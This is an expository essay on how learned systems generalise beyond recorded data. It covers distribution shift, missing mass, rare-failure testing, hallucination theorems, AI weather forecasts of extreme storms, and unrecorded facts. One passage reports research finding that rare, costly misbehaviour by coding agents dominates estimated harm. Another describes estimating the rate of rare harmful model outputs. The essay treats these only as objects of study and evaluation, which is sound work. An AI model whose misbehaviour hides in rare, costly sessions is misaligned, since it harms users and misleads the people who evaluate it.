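# Learning from recorded data: rare cases, unrecorded facts and the question of when a task is finished

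## What a system learns from recorded data, and what its test score guarantees

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. The examples come from recorded data, a fixed collection of past texts, images, logs or demonstrations. Spam filters, medical image readers and the language models behind chatbots are all built with some version of this method, and all are used on cases that nobody had recorded when training ended. Whether the rule holds for new cases depends on how they relate to the past ones, which nobody can determine from the recorded data alone.

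### Fitting a rule and testing it

A very simple spam filter might compute one number for each email, x, the share of the message's words that the recipient has used in their own mail. Sales messages from strangers tend to score low. The filter has one adjustable part, a threshold t, and sends a message to the spam folder if x is below t. An office supplies 1,000 old messages that its employees have labelled as spam or legitimate. The builder sets 200 of them aside and trains the filter on the other 800 by trying different thresholds and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If that threshold gets 32 of the 800 wrong, the training error is 4 percent.

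This figure makes the filter look more accurate than it is, because the builder chose t to suit those 800 messages. The builder did not use the 200 held-out messages to choose t, so they give a fairer estimate. If the filter gets 10 of them wrong, its test error is 5 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how far the test error is likely to be from the true error, which is the error over all the mail that the same office would go on producing. With 200 held-out messages, the test error is within about 10 percentage points of the true error at least 95 times in 100; with 20,000, it is within one point.

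### How a language model learns

Training a language model starts with the same procedure, except that nobody has to write labels. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the input is the preceding tokens and the label is the token that came next. Training raises the probability that the model gives to that token. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues text rather than answering questions.

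Developers therefore then train it on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response. In the open recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, this stage still uses next-token prediction, but on different text. Next, people compare pairs of answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains the usual method, in which a separate network, called a reward model, learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the language model's outputs in their place. In a further stage, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with a test suite. The last two stages commonly use reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

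A base model learns only from recorded data, but a finished assistant has also been trained on scores for answers that were in no record. The extra stages exist because people want something other than text prediction from the product. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a rater can often say which of two answers is better without being able to write the ideal one.

### The assumption behind the test score

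A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. The guarantee for the spam filter assumes that the training messages, the test messages and the messages the filter will meet in use are all drawn independently from one distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, observed that most machine learning research makes this assumption. Splitting the office's messages at random gives the 800 training messages and the 200 test messages the same distribution, including any peculiarities of the office, but it does not ensure that future mail will follow that distribution.

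If the mail a filter receives in use doesn't match the mail it was tested on, the test score guarantees nothing. The filter that errs on 5 percent of office mail would err every time for a new user who received only the sort of message that makes up that 5 percent. Testing on 200 held-out messages from the office can't rule this out, and testing on 200 million from the same office couldn't either.

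Milder versions are common. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who copies the spam settings of a work mailbox to a home computer, where the filter marks private emails as spam because it was trained only on professional ones. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are a fair test of that system, but requests from the public are not, because they have shorter sentences and more colloquial phrasing.

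The mismatch can also be hard to see. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are two standard collections of labelled pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that existing image classifiers lost accuracy on newly collected test pictures for each, and attributes the drop mainly to a difference in distribution between the old pictures and the new. If the cause had been the decade researchers spent tuning models against the same test pictures, newer models would have improved on the old pictures but not on the new ones. Instead, their advantage over earlier models was larger on the new pictures.

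### Three parts of the error in use

Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits the error that users experience into three parts:

error in use = training error + (error on the old distribution − training error) + (error in use − error on the old distribution)

Suppose the filter errs on 4 percent of its training messages, 5 percent of office mail at large and 18 percent of mail at home. The 18 percent is the sum of the 4 percent training error, a 1-point gap due to finite sampling and a 13-point gap due to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system is trained on and those it is used on.

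More data reduces the sampling gap. The classical bound on this gap, which Redko and colleagues restate, depends on the number of examples and on the flexibility of the family of rules. Flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of a single threshold is 1, and the bound then puts the gap, at 95 percent confidence, below 23 percentage points with 1,000 training messages, 2.7 points with 100,000 and 0.3 points with ten million. These are worst-case figures. Such bounds are often too loose to be useful in practice for large neural networks, so people rely on held-out tests instead.

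No amount of office mail reduces the 13 points. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) bounds the error in a new domain by the sum of four terms: the lowest error any rule in the family could reach there, the error added by learning from a sample, the change in the labelling rule and the change in the inputs. The sample size appears only in the second term.

The source of any additional data therefore matters. Adding labelled messages from the home mailbox reduces the shift, because it brings the training distribution closer to the distribution in use. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how best to weight a few such messages against a large old collection, and found that with enough of them the old collection should get no weight.

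### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each label occurs.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | The right label for a given input, P(y given x) | The user takes the office filter home, where most mail comes from friends and shops |
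| Label shift | The label frequencies, P(y) | What the cases with a given label look like, P(x given y) | A spam campaign triples the share of spam, but each spam message looks as before |
| Concept shift | The rule itself, P(y given x) | Possibly the inputs | The office signs a contract with a supplier whose offers the staff used to mark as spam |

Label shift can make a spam filter less reliable even when neither the filter nor either kind of message has changed. Suppose the filter catches 95 percent of spam and wrongly catches 5 percent of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, 95 percent of the messages in the spam folder belong there. If only 1 percent of mail is spam, that share falls to 16 percent. Under concept shift, the old labels are wrong for the new situation, so training on more of them reinforces the mistake.

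### A bound for learning across domains

Some guarantee is still possible if the old and new domains are related, and Ben-David and colleagues made the relation precise. Let S be the old domain, T the new one and h the rule that came out of training. With ε for the error rate, their bound is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one, plus d, which measures how differently the inputs are distributed, plus λ, the error of the best compromise. Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. The best compromise is the single rule g whose errors on the two domains have the smallest sum, and λ is that sum.

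The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on new mail only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on new mail exceeds their rate on old mail by at most ½ d. On old mail they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(g). Adding g's error rate on new mail to these two terms gives the bound.

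A builder can estimate d without any new labels by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the inputs are alike as far as this family of rules is concerned. But measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled cases from the new domain, according to Redko and colleagues, which the builder lacks. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large d permits failure but does not imply it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that much of language, such as parts of speech or positive and negative sentiment, is largely stable from one kind of text to another.

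### Why no guarantee comes free

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions a learner needs if it has labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. They considered three assumptions, namely that the inputs are similarly distributed, that some single rule does well in both domains, and that the right label for each input stays the same. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two assumptions are not enough for any algorithm. As Redko and colleagues state the theorems, there are then domains in which, however much data of these kinds the learner gets, some labelling of the new cases makes it wrong on at least half of them with probability at least one half.

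One of their examples can be applied to the spam filter. Suppose the old messages are all legitimate and have scores at odd thousandths (0.001, 0.003 and so on), while the new messages are all spam and have scores at even thousandths. Each score has one fixed label, and a threshold rule can barely distinguish the two streams. A filter that never flags anything is right about every old message and wrong about every new one. The example is artificial, but it shows why λ matters, because no threshold does well on both streams.

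A natural fix is to reweight the old messages so that they resemble the new ones. Ben David and colleagues proved that this can help greatly in one task and do great damage in another that looks the same to the learner. Suppose the old messages' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Messages between 0.85 and 0.95 are honest, and the rest are spam, including some fraud above 0.95 that copies the recipient's own phrases. The best threshold is 0.85, which misclassifies only the messages above 0.95. Now a new user receives only messages above 0.95. If they are fraud too, the old filter is always wrong, while a reweighted filter, which gives weight only to old messages above 0.95, is always right. If they are letters from the user's family, the old filter is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The builder has the same labelled old mail and the same unlabelled new mail in both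 cases. Any rule the builder chooses has error rates that add up to 100 percent across the two cases, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Arjovsky's general conclusion is that the problem is "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". Systems often work in new settings. When they do, some link between the old cases and the new ones holds in the world, but the training data cannot show that it does.

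### The argument, taken apart

Many people conclude from facts like these that AI systems will go on depending on human experts. Dan Shipper makes this case in Every's *After Automation* (2026). He writes that models learn from the "visible residue of human competence" and that the current generation "only knows about work that has been done", whereas people know what needs doing now. Shipper is cofounder and chief executive of Every, which sells AI tools and consulting, so the company stands to gain if readers accept that experts and AI belong together. Much of his evidence also comes from its own staff of almost 30. On Every's in-house test of rewriting a failing program, GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100, compared with the high 80s or low 90s for senior engineers, but Shipper expected models to reach that range within a year. His claim that models know only about work already done fits a base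 model better than one trained further on tasks with checkable results.

The broader argument contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

Records miss rare cases. If a certain fraud turns up once in 5,000 messages, a file of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing no example of it. If the office's mail does occasionally contain the fraud, this is a sampling problem, and a long enough file will include an example. Statisticians can also estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample. If the process behind the record would almost never produce the case, the case is out of distribution, and a longer file helps little.

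Records can also omit facts that a correct decision depends on. Suppose two messages both score 0.4 on a spam filter, but one is honest because the recipient met its sender at a trade fair last week. The meeting appears neither in the data nor in the input. Training on ten million more messages would only improve the estimate of how often a message scoring 0.4 is spam. The mistakes that remain set a minimum error rate for any rule that uses x alone. Shipper relies heavily on the claim that records omit facts when he writes that people are alive to a particular customer or codebase in a way that the training text is not. He also concedes that a model can adopt such a perspective once someone has put it in the prompt, so the omission depends on what people write down.

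Finally, records may not include the standard people use to accept work. The three-part sum can't detect this, because every term counts mistakes against the labels. If employees marked whatever annoyed them but the firm wanted to stop only fraud, the filter could score zero on all three terms and the firm would still reject it. The problem is worse for open-ended work, since a collection of finished programs seldom includes the condition under which somebody agreed that each was finished. Shipper's account of Every's rewriting test illustrates how much that condition can affect a score. He expects the score to fall close to zero if the prompt asks only for the recurring errors to be fixed, and to rise if it tells the model to check that the whole application works before reporting that it is done.

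## Rare cases that a finite sample misses

A record can be used to estimate how often cases missing from it will turn up, even though nobody can list those cases. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is based on the kinds of case that appear exactly once in the sample. Like the test score of the spam filter, it assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from one distribution.

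### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose a company has logged one million driverless car trips and sorted them by the most unusual event on each trip, such as a cyclist at a junction or a sofa in the road. In this log, 2,000 kinds of event appear exactly once.

Now take one trip out of the log at random and look for its kind among the other 999,999. The search fails only if that trip was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 2,000 trips in the million, or 0.2 percent. The next trip the company runs is also a random draw compared with a large log, so it has about the same chance of bringing something new. In general,

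missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (sample size)

On average, the shortcut overestimates the missing mass by less than 1/N, where N is the number of trips. If a kind has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N and summing over all kinds gives the average estimate, the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The true missing mass averages the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ, because a kind contributes p only if all N trips missed it. The terms differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add almost nothing to either sum. A single estimate can be further off. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite a guarantee that the error is at most around 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the distribution. For a million trips that is about 0.1 percentage points, though the typical error is far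 smaller when so few kinds appear exactly once.

A service that gives 500,000 rides a week could therefore expect up to 1,000 rides with a new kind of event in its first week. The number depends on how finely the company sorts its trips. If it separates sofas from armchairs, more kinds appear only once and the estimate goes up. If it treats every trip as its own kind, the estimate is 100 percent. The estimate covers only how often new kinds of events will occur, not what they will be or how much damage they will do.

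### How slowly more data helps

A longer log misses less, but how much it helps depends on how quickly the frequencies fall from the common kinds to the rare ones. If the kinds are ranked from most to least common, they follow a power law with exponent a when the kind at rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/rᵃ. Suppose that a is greater than 1. After N trips, the log will contain most kinds with a frequency well above 1/N and lack most of those well below it. The boundary lies near rank N^(1/a). The total frequency of all kinds beyond a rank R is roughly proportional to R^(1−a), so the missing mass shrinks in proportion to N^(−(a−1)/a).

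| Exponent a | Missing mass shrinks as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | N^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | N^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

With an exponent of 2, the company could get from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent by logging 100 million trips, which a large fleet can do. With an exponent of 1.1, it would need 10¹⁷ trips. Eight billion people each taking three trips a day would need more than 11,000 years to make that many.

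A company can roughly estimate the exponent from its log. Under a power law, the share of observed kinds that appear exactly once settles at 1/a as the sample grows, so it is about half when a is 2 and about 91 percent when a is 1.1. If nine in ten kinds appear only once, the company can expect little from collecting more of the same data. Low exponents are realistic for text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey from Google (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), describes the information in web text as roughly Zipfian, meaning that frequency is about inversely proportional to rank, which corresponds to an exponent near 1.

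### When rare cases carry most of the cost

Even when the missing mass is very small, the unseen cases can contain most of what matters. The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives a deliberately extreme example in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from his book. Someone estimates the average of a trillion numbers by sampling them. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1, so the average is 12 after five draws and 100 after ten. About one draw in a thousand gives a number near 1 million, which raises the average to about 1,000. One draw in a million gives a number near 10 billion, which raises the average to 10,000, where it stays through a billion draws. But the collection also includes 1,000 numbers of around 100 trillion, which bring the true average to 100,000.

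A person who draws a billion numbers has a 37 percent chance of seeing none of those 1,000. The missing mass then includes a one-in-a-billion event that accounts for nine tenths of the total. Levesque treats each number as the yearly deaths from a new technology meant to solve a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, roughly the number of US traffic deaths in 2012. Going by the average of 10,000, the technology would save lives, but the true average means it would nearly triple the deaths.

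Real losses have a ceiling, though. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, points out that an insurance company can't lose more than the value of all the buildings it covers. Levesque also admits that it isn't clear how a technology could kill 100 trillion of anything. If no year in his example can bring more than 8 billion deaths, the true average is about 9,100 a year, and the technology again looks better than the existing problem, even though it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. So when losses have a ceiling, the sample average does settle eventually, but it may take an enormous number of draws, and for some risks the average is the wrong measure anyway.

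Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, looked for this pattern in real use by estimating the cost of mistakes in 25,400 sessions of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with some independence. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, December 2026) reports that the costliest 10 percent of sessions account for 57 percent of the estimated cost, and the costliest 1 percent for 20 percent. If the costs followed an exponential distribution, a standard model for quantities with mild extremes, those shares would be about 33 and 6 percent.

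Two other curves fit the data much better. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of a cost above x falls as a power of x, and costs have no upper limit. A cutoff Pareto looks the same up to a certain cost, then drops much faster. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the most expensive one would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the plain one. We can't tell from the 25,400 sessions which curve is right, because the two differ mainly at costs too rare to appear in the data.

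Scheurer and colleagues use this to warn about system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Recent cards report less frequent misbehaviour, but training and evaluation mostly target common failures that do little harm, so total harm can rise while the number of incidents falls. Their cost data make this plausible but don't prove it, because the costs are estimates, they come from coding, and applying the curves to severe incidents means extrapolating well beyond the sampled sessions.

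### Testing for failures that almost never happen

Rare failures are hard to find by testing, even for someone who knows what to look for. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

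If a product passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent. With ten million uses a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were safe by test driving alone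 before releasing them.

Cars in commercial service have since covered about that distance. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. The mileage alone does not establish the rate of deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths at all, a system that stays the same throughout, and a fair sample of the roads people drive on. Waymo changed its software along the way, and it started in suburban Phoenix, which Skorburg describes as having new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine.

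Testers of language models have found ways to do better than the rule of three. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability of an unwanted output, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and the researchers extend this trend to forecast the risk for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested.

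*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes another approach, importance sampling. The researchers make an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, sample from it, and weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful outputs would only give an upper bound of 0.6 percent.

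Both methods need someone to name the harmful behaviour in advance, so they don't help with kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The forecasts also depend on the trend continuing past the tested range, an assumption much like the one that separates Apollo's two curves.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

For some of the facts a language model learns, missing mass leads almost directly to errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

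A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no one can work it out from other facts. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same sources would give birthdays absent from the text. A base model learns to imitate those sources, so about 20 percent of its own birthday statements will also be about people whose birthdays it never encountered. It can only guess these dates, and each guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The model will therefore be wrong about birthdays nearly 20 percent of the time, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

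Kalai and Vempala turned this argument into a theorem. They assume that the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that all of these facts are true. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for birthdays, and that the training text gives no reason to consider one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. One version of the theorem also requires the unseen statements to have the same expected frequency.

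The model also has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require that the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with that same frequency in the source. Under these conditions, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus a measure of miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

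Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the training examples contain either that answer or an admission of ignorance. The questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. With probability at least 99 percent,

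error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N, the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20 percent and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18.0 percent with 100 million examples but only 7.7 percent with one million, because the third term is still large. In the second half of the theorem, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to the minimum, at most 20.1 percent with 100 million examples.

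A model can escape the guarantee by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates its training text poorly. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities, whereas later stages of training can make a model less calibrated. Charts show that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Whether a finished assistant admits ignorance depends partly on how developers score it, and many tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

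The theorem also covers fewer errors than the paper's title suggests. Models are well known for inventing references to books and articles, but most publications appear many times in CVs, institutional pages and indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for a model to invent references, and suggest other causes such as limited capacity.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by being badly calibrated in some other way. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and true ones are a tiny fraction of the total, nearly all of that probability falls on false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model that never innovates never hallucinates in this framework, since it only repeats true training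 statements. Kalai and Vempala's weaker version of the theorem gave no meaningful bound for a large enough body of text, so it remained possible that more data would eventually solve the problem. Das and Srivastava showed, without the extra assumption about frequencies, that more training data alone does not remove the hallucinations as long as a model innovates.

The result of Das and Srivastava depends on a strong assumption, that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for arithmetic, because a model that has learned arithmetic can tell which of two unseen sums is right. The result applies to facts about birthdays and lunches, but it does not apply where the training data contain a pattern that carries over to new statements.

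A model can also miss facts that appear a few times in its training data, and the Good-Turing estimate does not count these. Badhe and colleagues attribute part of this to the training procedure. Each appearance of a fact adjusts the model slightly, so a fact's total effect is proportional to its frequency, and adjustments from common text can overwrite it. A rare name may also be split into many tokens, and some methods of generating text discard improbable tokens even when one of them is correct. Badhe and colleagues distinguish rarity by language, culture, specialised field and time. Rarity by time includes both events after training and history that few people write about online. In one medical study they cite, open models failed to predict about 60 percent of the rare diseases in patients' records, even when the prompt described the relevant signs. Much of the evidence in their survey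 concerns older models, and they also cite work in which larger models retained more rare facts.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can run a cleaner experiment in weather forecasting, because they can remove a kind of event from the record and see what happens. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast from past weather. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it does not appear in the training data.

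The researchers trained separate versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015. Some versions were trained on the full record. Others were trained without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, and a third group without those storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. The researchers then tested all versions on forecasting Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

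The versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But Sun and colleagues found that the model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms when its training data contained no strong storms from any ocean basin. The data still included weaker cyclones, but the model did not extrapolate from them. When the data included strong storms from other basins, the model showed promise in forecasting them in the basin where it had no examples. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh called this finding encouraging and unexpected.

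Because the versions differed only in their training data, the missing storms are the likely cause of the failure. An average score would have hidden the failure, since cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure and tests newer AI models on 178 cyclones. These models were trained on a record that included strong storms, so the test concerns storms that are rare but not absent. Like the leading physics-based system, they produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. The AI model FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could compare. The AI models' advantage over the physics-based system was also larger near cyclones than over the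 globe as a whole.

But FGN and a second AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based system stayed closer to the reference data. Rarity may not be the only reason, because both models did most of their training on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Training on more years of ERA5 would repeat that error. *WeatherNext Cyclones*, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

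Physics-based models still forecast some events missing from the recorded data better than AI models do, as the title of *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* indicates. One likely reason is that their equations of motion hold for a record heatwave and an ordinary summer alike, whereas a purely data-driven model has to learn those relationships from examples.

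### New cases that are not hard

The errors that a system makes on new kinds of case are the product of two quantities:

errors from new kinds = missing mass × error rate on new kinds

The Good-Turing estimate gives only the chance that the next case is of a kind missing from the log. It treats each kind as unrelated to every other, so a sofa in the road is as new as a flood if the log contains neither. But a car that stops for any large object in its lane will stop for a sofa even if the log contains none.

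The error rate on new cases can be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. A log of one million additions of two six-digit numbers would contain hardly any repeats, because there are 810 billion possible pairs. The missing mass would be close to 100 percent, yet a system that had learned to add digits and carry would get the new sums right. With birthdays, the missing mass might be only 20 percent, but a model that has to guess the new ones will get nearly all of them wrong. Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic from their theorem for this reason. They also note that the result would be weaker for people with predictable eating habits, since a model could correctly state what such a person had for lunch on a day that no document mentions.

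*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues, more pessimistically, that rare problems in the real world differ in kind, so fixing one doesn't help with the next and repeated fixes never bring the failure rate close to zero. This is true if the rare cases have nothing useful in common, but the number of cases that appear only once in a log can't show whether they do. To find out, the builder has to test the system on new kinds of case, as Sun and colleagues did by withholding storms from the training data.

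AI weather models do well on some of those tests. In April 2024, Dubai had heavier rain than any in its own records, though other parts of the world had seen comparable rain. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines how the models handled the Dubai rain. Smart Cities Dive reports that, as with the cyclones, the models could forecast an event that was new to one region because they had learned from similar events in another.

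## Facts that the record leaves out

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will make his weekly trip to the cinema. The formula is usually right, but an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should bet against it.

Broken legs are rare, but a longer record won't help if it has no column for injuries. Suppose that people like this man go to the cinema in 90 percent of ordinary weeks, that nobody goes with a newly broken leg, and that such injuries affect 0.2 percent of weeks. A record of ten million weeks would include about 20,000 weeks with such an injury, but they would appear only as unexplained absences. The formula's estimate would settle at 89.8 percent for everyone, which is right on average but no use for predicting whether the man with the broken leg will go.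 A weather record, by contrast, already has columns for wind and pressure, so a model can learn from a strong storm added to it.

Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts it with statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem would remain even with an infinite sample. If u stands for the unrecorded fact, the best estimate that anyone can make from the recorded input x is an average over everything u might be:

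P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · P(u | x)

To get closer to P(y | x, u), the right probability for the case at hand, a system needs a record of u or of something correlated with u.

Meehl did not mean the broken-leg case to justify experts overruling formulas whenever they like. In a 1989 paper in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. A broken leg is unusually good evidence because anybody can check it and it almost certainly prevents a trip to the cinema, whereas a clinician's sense that a patient is a special case often has neither advantage.

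A fact can be missing from the record because nobody measured it or because it happened after data collection ended. It may be part of a skill that people used but never put into words. It may also be the outcome of an action nobody took.

### The treatment missing from the pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

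Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. One of the project's datasets records 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings. None of them describes the treatment a patient received or how long the patient waited before seeking help.

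Some invented figures show how the missing treatment reverses the lesson. Suppose that with ordinary care, 11 percent of patients without asthma die and 20 percent of patients with asthma do. Intensive care cuts the asthmatic patients' risk to 5 percent, and 90 percent of them get it, while everyone else gets ordinary care. The recorded death rate for asthmatic patients is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

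A model trained on this file learns that asthma is associated with a lower risk of death, 6.5 percent instead of 11. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients will be among the first sent home. They will then lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and their risk will rise to 20 percent.

A column for treatment would expose the mistake, because among patients who received ordinary care, asthma nearly doubles the death rate. But that comparison depends on the few asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. If every asthmatic patient had received it, the file would contain none who had ordinary care, and no analysis of the file alone could estimate their death rate without intensive care.

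A held-out test would not reveal the problem either. The held-out patients were treated in the same hospitals, so the asthma rule makes predictions about them more accurate. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although they knew ways to repair the asthma pattern in a neural network, they couldn't inspect the network for similar patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could then have recommended sending them home.

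Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It again linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with lung disease or chest pain also got earlier or more aggressive care. Someone with medical knowledge can delete such a term from the model or reverse its sign, but that knowledge has to come from outside the file, and the 46 features can't confirm that better care explains the lower risk.

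### Skills that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face or balance on a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. Philosophers and economists call this tacit knowledge, and it is a common reason for thinking that machines trained on written records will miss much of what experts do.

The argument is only partly right, because machine learning does not need stated rules. If a file contains a million photographs, each labelled with the name of the person in it, a system can learn to match faces to names even though nobody has ever explained how. The skill is impossible to learn only if the file omits what people were responding to or how they responded.

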